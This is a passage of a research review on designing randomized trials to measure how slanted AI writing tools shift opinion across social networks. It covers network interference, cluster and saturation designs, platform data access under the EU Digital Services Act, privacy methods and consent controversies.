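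We want to know how opinion would differ between a world where everyone has the AI writing button and a world where nobody does. An ordinary randomized trial compares people who have the button with people who don't, while both groups live in the same world. The two comparisons give the same result if one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else. Otherwise, the trial's estimate can be too small, too large or zero.

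### How opinions pass through a tool

The model by Tsirtsis and colleagues shows how the answer can be zero. It puts each person's opinion on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and updates it in rounds:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' posts

Neighbours are the people whose posts someone reads. The weight λ is that person's stubbornness. At λ = 1 they never move from their starting opinion, and at λ = 0 they simply adopt the average of what they read. Without a tool, a post expresses its writer's current opinion, *x*. With the tool, it expresses

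f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

where *v* is the one position that the tool leaves alone, and 1 − *m* is how strongly it pulls every other position towards *v*. With *v* at 0.8, the tool makes mild supporters sound keener and opponents sound softer, and it slightly tones down the most enthusiastic.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and uses the tool, with λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.8. A post by someone at 0.5 comes out at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.515, so one edit moves it by 0.015. After a round of reading such posts, everyone's opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.515, or about 0.511. The next posts start from there, come out at 0.525 and move opinion to 0.517. The steps get smaller because people's starting opinions keep pulling them back. Opinion settles at the point where another round changes nothing:

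*x* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.95*x* + 0.04)

*x* = 0.178 ÷ 0.335 ≈ 0.531

The final shift is 0.031, about twice the size of a single edit. In this model, people change their minds only because of what they read, not because they use the tool.

Now suppose researchers give the tool to a random half of the users, in a well-mixed network where everyone reads much the same posts. The average post is halfway between *x* and 0.95*x* + 0.04, which is 0.975*x* + 0.02, so opinion settles at

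*x* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.975*x* + 0.02)

*x* = 0.164 ÷ 0.3175 ≈ 0.517

Both groups have moved by the same amount, 0.017, because they started in the same place and read the same things. The trial therefore finds a difference of zero, even though everyone would move by 0.031 if everyone had the tool. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around zero. With enough people, the trial would pass an equivalence test, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the tool has no meaningful effect.

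The same problem affects experiments that don't measure opinions. *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Trencséni, 2023) simulates a feature that gets people to post more, which in turn gets their friends to post more. Users with the feature were surrounded by users without it, so their friends' posts encouraged them less than they would after a full launch. Their own extra posts also led the control group to post more. The trial therefore underestimated the effect of a launch, by an amount that didn't depend on the size of the treatment group.

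### How far to trust the model

When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, Tsirtsis and colleagues show that

final shift = average edit × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With *m* at 0.95, the multiplier is 6.2 if stubbornness is 0.1 and 2.1 if it is 0.3. If stubbornness is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95, so the network slightly shrinks the effect of the edit, and if it is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.11. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on stubbornness, which the researchers chose rather than measured.

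They also ran simulations on records of real social networks. The main network came from Twitter and had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They modeled the tool using the pattern they had found in Gemma 3 12B's edits on each topic, instead of a straight-line formula. A random share of users had the tool and used it for every post.

On abortion, 40% of the simulated users started in favour, so the average opinion was initially "against". It moved towards "in favour" as more people used the tool, which leans that way. With 60% of users on the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off edit. The shift was largest when people weren't stubborn and the two sides were nearly equal, with the tool favouring the slightly smaller one. Simulations on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and a larger Google Plus network gave similar results, as did a version in which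 people with strong opinions used the tool less.

These simulations use real networks and real edits, but the starting opinions and the rule by which people change them are invented. Researchers have tested the original version of that rule, without AI, on human subjects. The simulated users take every post at face value, and nothing outside the network, such as television or family, influences them. A round could represent a day or a year, so the model can't be used to decide how long a trial should last.

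I think the model is a very good reason not to rely on individual randomization, but weak evidence about how large the effect on readers would be. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform to measure that effect.

### Giving the tool to whole groups

The usual remedy is cluster randomization. Researchers divide users into groups of people who mostly read one another's posts, then randomly assign each group so that either all or none of its members get the tool. In the worked example, if people read only posts from their own group, opinion would settle at 0.531 in the groups with the tool and stay at 0.5 in the others, so the trial would measure the full shift of 0.031.

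People who use a writing tool for work email mostly write to colleagues, so a workplace is a ready-made cluster. On a social network, researchers have to find the clusters with an algorithm that looks for groups of people with many ties to each other and few to anyone else.

Members of such groups still have many connections outside them. In *Detecting Network Effects* (2017), Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues described dividing LinkedIn's whole network into clusters. When they made 1,000 clusters of about 44,000 members each, only 36% of connections were between members of the same cluster. With 10,000 clusters of about 4,400 members each, the share was 21%.

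The table shows how this leakage affects the worked case, assuming that half the clusters have the tool and that people spread the rest of their reading evenly across the whole network.

| Share of reading reserved for own cluster | Opinion in clusters with the tool | Opinion in clusters without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| 80% | 0.525 | 0.507 | 0.018 |
| 40% | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.005 |
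| 0% | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0 |

The measured difference between treated and control clusters shrinks faster than the share of reading that stays inside the cluster. When that share is 80%, the measured difference is 56% of the full effect, and when it is 40%, the difference is 17%. This is because treated clusters read some untreated writing, while writing from treated clusters also shifts opinions in the control clusters, and both happen again in every round.

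A Facebook experiment shows a similar loss with real people. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived posts. The old design showed a row of emojis, and the new one hid them behind a single button. This is much like testing a writing tool, because the change affects what one person sends and the researchers want to know how it affects the recipients.

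People with the new design sent 24% fewer emoji replies. When Facebook assigned the design to individuals, the researchers detected no change in the emoji replies that story creators received (0.7%, plus or minus 2.4), because creators in both groups received replies from viewers with and without the design. When Facebook assigned it to clusters, creators in the treated clusters received 6.4% fewer emoji replies (plus or minus 0.9) than those in the control clusters, and became slightly less likely to post stories.

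Clustering revealed an effect that the ordinary trial had missed, but probably not all of it. Every reply sent is also received by someone, so if all users had the new design, replies received should fall by about as much as replies sent, which is 24%. The cluster comparison showed roughly a quarter of that drop, with about 40% of interactions inside the clusters.

### Varying the share of people who have the tool

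Cluster randomization measures the effects on writers and readers together. To separate them, researchers can use a saturation design, in which they randomly choose what share of each cluster gets the tool and then randomly choose who gets it. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) points out that this design becomes cluster randomization if every share is 0% or 100%, and individual randomization within each cluster if every cluster has the same share.

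Suppose that using the tool shifts a writer's opinion by 0.05 s.d., and that reading what others write shifts a person's opinion by 0.04 s.d. if everyone around them has the tool, or by 0.02 s.d. if half of them do. Suppose also that everyone who gets the tool uses it, and that effects don't spread between clusters.

| Share of cluster with the tool | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|
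| 0% | 0 | – |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100% | – | 0.09 |

Within the half-treated clusters, people with the tool differ from people without it by 0.05 s.d., which is the effect on the writer. People without the tool in those clusters differ from people in the untreated clusters by 0.02 s.d. Because neither group used the tool, this difference is the effect of reading what others wrote with it. The difference between fully treated and untreated clusters, 0.09 s.d., is the effect of a full launch.

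A trial may need only these three shares. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) works out a design for detecting spillovers as clearly as possible, and finds that researchers can carry it out with shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. *Causal clustering* (2023) instead recommends all-or-nothing clusters to researchers who mainly want an unbiased estimate of the overall effect, because people in a partly treated cluster experience neither of the two conditions being compared. A company can therefore skip the half-treated clusters if it only wants to know what launching the tool would do, but researchers need them to learn why opinion moved.

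Splitting the clusters three ways leaves fewer in each condition, and standard methods can be unreliable with very few clusters. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, offer a test that works with any number of clusters. They compare the outcomes of untreated people in clusters where different shares of people were treated, using two shares at a time. They then repeatedly shuffle the two shares among those clusters and recalculate the difference. If there are no spillovers, the actual difference should be typical of those produced by shuffling.

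The teaching example has four clusters, two with 60% of people treated and two with 20%. There are only six ways to assign those shares to the clusters, so even the most extreme result would have a P value of 1/6, which is weak evidence of an effect. With ten clusters at each share, there are 184,756 ways, so a much smaller P value is possible.

### Counting how many friends have the tool

Another approach is to keep the assignment unchanged and compare people according to what their neighbours were assigned. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, do this with an exposure mapping, a rule that determines the kind of exposure a person received from the complete list of who has the tool and that person's place in the network. A simple mapping for a writing tool would have four kinds of exposure, depending on whether someone has the tool and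 whether at least 80% of the accounts they follow have it.

People's chances of each level of exposure differ, even when the tool is assigned by coin toss. Someone who follows three accounts reaches 80% exposure only if all three have the tool, which happens 12.5% of the time. Someone who follows ten needs at least eight to have it, which happens 5.5% of the time. The high-exposure group would contain too many people who follow few accounts. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each person by one over their probability of being in the group, so the first person would count 8 times and the second about 18 times.

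Someone who follows 100 accounts has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 80% exposure. Weighting can't fix this, because the group won't contain anyone like them. Cluster randomization makes such high exposure much more common, so it works well with weighting.

The mapping also has to be correct. Aronow and Samii's main results require that if two assignments give a person the same exposure, that person's outcome is the same under both. Counting followed accounts violates this requirement if one of them posts 20 times a day and the others never post. Researchers could improve the mapping by weighting each account by how often the person read it before the trial. Counting the AI-edited posts that each person actually read during the trial would reintroduce self-selection, because that number depends on which writers chose to press the button and which posts the feed's algorithm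 showed.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) is the most famous study of this kind. It covered the American adults who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote that showed the faces of friends who said they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

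Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with faces than among those who saw nothing. But 98% of all users had seen that reminder, so people in both groups had many friends who had seen it. If those friends persuaded people to vote, they did so in both groups, and the 0.39-point difference doesn't include that effect.

To find that effect, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the reminder with the friends of people who hadn't. Each close friend who had seen it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the assignments at random, 95% of the estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so the real estimate was slightly above that range. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers estimated that the reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through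 close friends. If those figures are right, the simple comparison missed more than 80% of the effect.

I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the cut-off for a "close" friend arbitrarily, and a repeat during the 2012 presidential election gave a smaller ratio. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimated that a similar reminder in that election brought out 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through close friends, with an effect of 0.10 percentage points per friend.

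The 2012 experiment also tested two ways of delivering the message, a banner at the top of the page and stories in the feed about friends who had voted. The banner influenced the close friends of people who saw it, but the stories didn't seem to (0.01 points per friend, well inside the range expected by chance). This is slight evidence against a writing tool having large effects on readers, since posts written with it also reach them through the feed. But the stories lacked the banner's voting button and link to polling places, so the difference may not be due to their position on the page.

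LinkedIn has used a design that measures the influence of friends more directly. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) built each cluster from one member, the ego, and that member's immediate connections. For a writing tool, researchers could give the tool to all of an ego's connections or to none of them, leave the ego without it, and survey only the egos. Two egos who share many connections can't both be in the trial, which limits the sample. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), a later version of the method found five times as many usable clusters. The design can measure how people are influenced by their immediate connections, but not how opinions spread through the wider network over months.

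### Running both kinds of trial at once

Researchers may not know in advance whether spillovers are large enough to justify clusters. Saveski and colleagues found a neat way to check, which is to run both kinds of trial at the same time:

1. Divide the network into clusters.
2. Randomly send some clusters to an individual trial and the rest to a cluster trial.
3. In the individual trial, assign the tool person by person. In the cluster trial, assign it to whole clusters.
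4. Estimate the effect in each trial and compare the two.

If no one's assignment affects anyone else, the estimates from the individual and cluster trials should agree apart from chance. In the saturation example, the estimate would be 0.05 s.d. in the individual trial and 0.09 in the cluster trial. The method doesn't require guessing how influence travels, although better clusters make it more likely to detect such effects.

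In 2016, Saveski and colleagues compared a cluster trial with an individual trial for each of two changes to LinkedIn's feed algorithm, measuring how often members engaged with their feeds. The first test ran for two weeks on 20% of members and found no significant difference between the trials (P = 0.42). The second ran for four weeks on 36% of members, and the estimate in the cluster trial was about two and a half times that in the individual trial (reported P = 0.048).

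That second result is weaker than it looks. It was significant only after the researchers subtracted each member's earlier activity, and without that step P was 0.26. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Dividing the difference by its listed standard deviation gives a P value of about 0.57. The researchers multiplied their figures by a constant to hide the raw numbers, but that shouldn't change the ratio, so the table may contain a mistake. The direction is plausible, because members who engage more give their connections more to engage with, but Facebook's experiments are much better evidence of interference.

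Facebook's other published example shows that interference can also make an effect look too large. A team changed its job listings to promote vacancies with few applicants, then counted applications to vacancies that had none. Karrer and colleagues report that such applications rose by 72% when the team assigned the change to individuals, but by 50% when it assigned the change to whole commuting areas. In the individual trial, people with the change applied to these vacancies first. When people in the control group then applied for the same jobs, their applications no longer counted, which lowered the control group's figure.

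If livelier posts edited with an AI writing tool crowd other posts out of the feed, users without the tool will get fewer replies than they would if nobody had it. A trial that randomizes individual users would then overstate how many replies the tool adds, because some of those replies would otherwise have gone to the control group.

### The price of clusters

In the job experiment, the margin of error was 5 points for the individual trial and 18 points for the cluster trial. We'd expect a margin that wide from a sample about one-twelfth the size of the individual trial's. The cluster trial's margin is wider partly because there are fewer than 20,000 commuting areas in the world.

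The general problem is that people in the same cluster resemble each other. If a cluster consists mostly of teachers, its hundredth member tells us less about opinion on AI in schools than a stranger would. With *n* people from each cluster, and a correlation of *r* between the answers of two people in the same cluster, the required sample is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*

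The factor is 1 when *r* is 0, so clustering doesn't reduce precision. It rises to *n* when *r* is 1, because everyone in a cluster then gives the same answer and the cluster provides only as much information as one person.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. If *r* were 0.01 in LinkedIn's clusters of about 4,400 members, the design effect would be 1 + 4,399 × 0.01, or about 45. Detecting a difference of 0.03 s.d. without a baseline survey would then take about 780,000 people per group, compared with 17,400 under individual assignment.

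*n* is the number of people in each cluster who answer the survey, not the number who get the tool. If the platform gives the tool to everyone in a cluster but surveys only 20 of them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.01 = 1.19. The trial then needs about 20,700 answers per group, from 1,035 clusters. Surveying a few people in many clusters is nearly always better than surveying many people in a few. With *r* at 0.01, surveying an entire cluster never gives more information than surveying 100 independent people, however large the cluster is.

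Leakage is harder to overcome. If only 40% of people's reading is reserved for their own cluster, the worked case suggests that a true effect of 0.03 s.d. would show up as a difference of about 0.005 s.d. Detecting that takes 33 times as many people, or about 34,000 clusters per group, but LinkedIn's network yielded only 10,000 in total. Larger clusters would leak less, but there would be fewer of them. Karrer and colleagues note that a single cluster containing everybody would capture all the interference but have no statistical power.

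Researchers disagree about how to make this trade-off. Saveski and colleagues insisted on clusters of equal size, because a few huge ones can dominate the group they are assigned to. Karrer and colleagues tested both equal and unequal clusters on a network of about 2 billion users, and found that an algorithm that allows very unequal clusters kept far more ties inside them for about the same precision. They achieved this partly by adjusting for how people had behaved before the experiment. In trials based on commuting areas, this adjustment could cut standard errors by more than 30%, about as much as doubling the sample would. I find the Facebook evidence from Karrer and colleagues more persuasive because it compares the two approaches directly, but it depends on a good measure from before the trial, which for opinions means a baseline survey in every cluster.

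Clusters also go out of date as people join the site and make new connections. Facebook has to stop every experiment that uses a set of clusters before it can refresh them. In a year-long trial of a writing tool, more of the tool's effect would therefore probably spread between clusters towards the end, when any cumulative change in opinion should be easiest to detect.

Workplace email may be a better place to look for effects on readers than a public social network. A company that sells a writing tool for work email could assign it to whole workplaces. These clusters would be easy to define, and leakage would be small because people at work mostly read what their colleagues write. But people seldom discuss abortion or gun control in work email, so the trial would have to measure opinions on a topic they do write about, such as whether their employer should use more AI.

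Even without leakage, a trial on a public network would have to give the tool to about 4.6 million people (1,035 clusters of 4,400 members) and withhold it from as many more. Outside researchers can't run a trial that large with a browser extension. They would need the company to assign the tool and share its records of who reads whom.

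## Data access, independence and consent

A company that assigns the tool and supplies the records has an interest in the trial's results. Its users also have an interest, because the trial would change what they write and read. An outside observer closely followed the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020, so they show how far a contract can address these problems.

### What Meta controlled in 2020

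Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. Facebook (2020) published the terms when it announced the project. The company paid for the research but didn't pay the academics. It could review papers and remove confidential or personally identifying information, but it couldn't veto the findings. Both sides registered their hypotheses in advance, and they asked for explicit consent from everyone whose individual data they analysed.

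Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. Wagner's work included more than 500 hours of meetings and 41 interviews. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. But they never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They checked code and watched over shared screens as Meta's researchers ran it. Academics often become temporary employees of a social media company to get such data, but this team wanted no financial tie to Meta.

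Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it limited what the academics could test. They could switch people to a chronological feed or pay them to leave, but they couldn't invent a new kind of feed. The same restriction would be a serious problem for a trial of writing tools, because researchers could withdraw an "Improve my post" button but probably couldn't build the corrected version that isolates the effect of slant.

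Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for future research because it was "independence by permission". One team had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have supplied network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had said that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders won't ask about an edit to a writing tool's instructions if they don't know it happened, so the contract should require the company to report every edit.

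Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. Wagner thought Meta may have wanted the first headlines to be about null results, or may simply have started with the studies that were quickest to analyse. Meta then wanted to publish its own statement about the findings before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. Wagner thought Meta claimed more in the statement than the papers showed. A contract for a writing-tool trial could set the order of publication and the timing of announcements before anyone sees the results.

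Neil Malhotra, one of the academics, defended the arrangement to Savchuk by arguing that researchers who want a company's internal data can work with the company or wait for the law to change, or they "just can't do the research". That is a fair defence of the decision to take part in 2020, but it doesn't answer Wagner's objection that the company decided which experiments researchers could run.

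### Working without the company

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's permission for their experiment on its feeds, so the company couldn't influence their questions or delay their paper. They needed approval from an ethics committee at the University of St. Gallen and money to pay participants. X gave them no help, so they could test only the two feeds it already offered.

Their final sample was about a fifth the size of the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. They also had to ask participants for information that Meta could look up. About 48% shared their usernames, and only 12% ran the browser extension at the end. They could therefore directly check only a small group to see whether people kept to their assigned feed, and people who install research software may be better than others at following instructions.

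People may be even less willing to share their drafts. Suppose a trial has 17,400 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.03 s.d., and 12% of them share what they write. That leaves about 2,100 people per group with records, and the smallest detectable effect among them is 0.09 s.d. The trial could still use survey answers from everyone as its main outcome. The shared drafts would show how people used the tool, if those who shared them used it much as the others did.

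Researchers can also get records through data donation. A participant requests a copy of their own data from a company, as European privacy law entitles them to do, then uses a program on their computer to remove names and irrelevant material and sends the rest to the researchers. This can work with email services and word processors as well as social networks.

However, the company's copy may leave out suggestions that the person rejected, and donors are self-selected. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) describes WildChat, a collection of more than three million donated ChatGPT conversations, as far smaller and less representative than the data companies hold. Donated records also don't create a control group, so researchers would still have to assign versions of the tool at random, for example through an extension.

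### How Article 40 works

In the European Union, researchers can ask a regulator to make a company share data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Meta, X, Google and LinkedIn all run designated services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to civic discourse and elections. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

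Article 40 of the Act gives researchers access to data for studying those risks. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public, such as posts and follower counts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which would include the drafts people submit to a writing tool, but only "vetted researchers" can use it. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will use it only for the research they described. They must also show that the data is necessary and proportionate, as the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). They must belong to a research institution, though it needn't be in the EU.

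A request for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in their own country or in the country where the platform is based.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether they qualify. If they do, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
3. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A dispute can go to mediation.
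4. The platform provides the data on the conditions that the coordinator has set.

The European Commission sets out the details of this procedure in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules adopted under the main law. Platforms can suggest how researchers should get access, but the coordinator decides. Meta made such decisions itself in 2020, so this procedure is considerably more independent, at least on paper.

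In practice, the procedure has been slow. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data the same day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, even though two team members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access. For example, the team hadn't proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests.

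The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Some of the requests concerned AI features. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a keynote that regulators had approved none, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). This conflicts with *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), which reported twelve days earlier that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. Even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, it was a rare exception almost a year after the portal opened.

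Researchers have also struggled to get public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*). Researchers planning a trial for 2027 should apply for access early and design the trial so that it can go ahead without the data.

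### Which writing tools the law covers

Article 40 applies most clearly to a writing tool inside a designated social network. The network's risk assessment has to cover the design of the service and its related systems, including algorithmic ones, and an "Improve my post" button is part of the service. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that a language model could be in scope if a company integrates it into a designated service (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*). Researchers could therefore ask LinkedIn for records of the button it withdrew, if it still has them. The research would have to concern risks in the EU, so researchers could not use Article 40 to get data for a trial among Americans.

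The position of standalone assistants is less certain. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with extra duties from January 2027. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but someone who pastes in a post and asks for a better version may not trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The Next Web noted that the extent of OpenAI's duties would remain unclear until the Commission published its decision. Google Search and Bing are the only other designated search engines, so a separate assistant such as Claude is outside these rules.

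Word processors and email are almost certainly outside them too. The DSA's rules for platforms concern services that spread information to the public, and a private document or message doesn't do that. Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* reported that the Commission designated only WhatsApp's public channels. The Commission likewise designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messages. Leaving out email is unfortunate for a trial of writing tools, because workplaces that share an email system are the easiest clusters to define. Researchers who want to study them will need an agreement with the service provider or the employer.

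Even where Article 40 applies, it gives access to data but no right to run experiments. A regulator can't use it to make LinkedIn assign a corrected writing tool to half its members. Researchers could instead ask for the records of an experiment that the company ran for its own purposes. The preamble to the delegated act lists the results of A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a feature, as an example of data they can request. Those records could show how a tool changed people's posts, but probably not what people believed, because companies rarely survey their users about abortion or gun control.

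A platform might also interpret "data" narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and argues that companies try to limit it to aggregated, predefined datasets. Country averages would be of little use in a trial that requires records of what the tool suggested to each person. A company could also call its model's instructions a trade secret, although X publishes the ones for "Explain this post".

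### Whether EU law misses slanted edits

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slanted edits are legal under current EU law, even if they shift opinion across a network. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* quotes one of them, law professor Sandra Wachter, as saying the law "has yet to catch up with" this kind of influence.

Tsirtsis and colleagues begin their case with the EU's AI Act. Its strict rules for political uses cover systems *intended* to influence elections or votes, and a button for improving posts has no such purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits. Developers of the largest models must also manage systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that slant would count as one. The duty to label AI-written text applies only to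 text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

They consider the DSA more promising, because slanted edits might affect civic discourse or freedom of expression. But they aren't sure a court would treat the edits as a systemic risk without further research showing that they cause such effects. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies.

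The DSA's wording provides a partial answer. Platforms must assess "actual or foreseeable" effects on civic discourse, so nobody has to prove that harm has already happened. Article 40 also covers research that helps to detect a systemic risk, which would make little sense if applicants first had to show that the risk was real. Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that ChatGPT's risk assessment should cover how the system selects and ranks information, because this affects public debate even when nothing in an answer is illegal.

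The gap in the rules therefore seems larger for correcting slant than for studying it. A company that finds its AI writing button favours gun control has no clear duty to change it, whereas researchers have a reasonable case for access to the records. It is not yet known whether a regulator would agree, and the doubts about enforcement look justified so far.

### Finding out what people ask for

Before choosing topics, researchers need to know how often people use writing tools on political text. If one request in 50 concerns a contested issue, someone who uses the tool 50 times during a trial will get about one relevant edit.

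OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish figures on how people use their products. Marsh objects that these reports concentrate on work and that the companies still control what outsiders learn. Marsh proposes a public service modelled on Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term without revealing who searched for it.

During the 2024 regional elections in Germany, Marsh and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people's prompts contained certain election terms. Microsoft voluntarily supplied some monthly counts, which rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The counts didn't show what people were asking, and the researchers couldn't refine their request after seeing them.

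A similar index for writing tools would need to separate requests for rewriting from requests for information, because "gun control" could appear in either. Researchers could then use it to choose topics that people write about and to estimate how much infrequent use would dilute the average effect, but not to determine whether the edits changed anyone's mind.

### The records a trial needs

Before assigning anyone to a group, the company should agree to keep the following records, which it may not be able to reconstruct later.

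| Record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Each person's assigned version, with dates | To compare the groups as the lottery made them, including people who never used the tool |
| The draft and the request | To measure the tool's changes against what the person wrote |
| Every suggestion the person saw | To cover people who read suggestions without accepting them |
| What the person accepted, edited and published | To separate the tool's slant from the writer's own choices |
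| Model version, settings and full instructions | To detect changes to either version during the trial |
| Amount of pasted text and time spent typing | To look for signs of outside chatbots |
| Posts that each surveyed reader saw | To estimate the effect on readers |

Researchers need the draft, the suggestion and the published text together. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggestions would move drafts an average of 0.08 towards support for AI in schools, but the published posts are only 0.03 closer to support than the drafts. Writers removed more than half of the slant by rejecting or editing suggestions. Researchers who had only the published posts would underestimate the tool's slant, and those who had only the suggestions would overestimate how much of it reached readers.

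### Analysing private text without releasing it

Drafts can reveal more than posts, because people delete things before they publish. An email draft may also quote the person it replies to, who never agreed to take part. But researchers rarely need to read the text.

Researchers could give the company a program that runs on the company's own computers and scores each draft, suggestion and published version for slant. The company would then release only the topic, the scores and a random code for each person. To check that the company had run the program unchanged, researchers could mix in test drafts whose scores they already knew. They would still need people to check the scores against some real text, and volunteers could donate drafts for this.

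A polling company could hold the survey answers separately, so that the platform never learns what its users believe. Facebook described a similar separation for the 2020 project, saying it would never possess participants' voter records because its survey partner, NORC, would have two independent companies match them. In a writing-tool trial, an independent body could join the slant scores to the survey answers and then delete the codes. The researchers would run their analysis on that body's computers and take away only the results.

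Even an average can reveal something about a person if the group is small. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each result. The amount of noise depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

Suppose researchers want the average slant of the edits, with one score per person between −1 and 1. Changing one person's score can move the average of *n* people by at most 2/*n*. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

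√2 × 2 ÷ (*n* × ε)

With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the noise is about 0.0003, negligible compared with a slant of 0.08. With 50 people, it is about 0.06, nearly as large as the slant. The method is therefore suited to comparing large groups but not to examining small ones closely.

Each further result uses up some of the privacy budget. If the researchers want 100 results from the same 10,000 people under a total ε of 1, each result gets an ε of 0.01, and its noise grows to about 0.03. This is another reason for them to choose their main outcomes in advance.

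### Two experiments without consent

These methods protect people's data, but they don't settle whether researchers may change what people read or write. Two experiments became notorious because the people in them hadn't agreed to take part.

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. For one group they withheld some posts containing positive words, and for another they withheld some containing negative words. They then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was only 0.02 standard deviations. Because the study measured what people wrote, they may have matched the tone of their feeds without feeling any different.

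The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Critics objected that agreeing to a website's terms isn't the same as agreeing to an experiment on one's emotions, and that nobody could opt out. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked, said its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

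Kramer, who worked at Facebook, answered that the company had wanted to know whether its product made people unhappy. The withheld posts were still available on friends' own pages. Kramer also apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and for how it had described the research. Other defenders pointed out that Facebook's ranking always withholds some posts, usually without anyone studying the effects.

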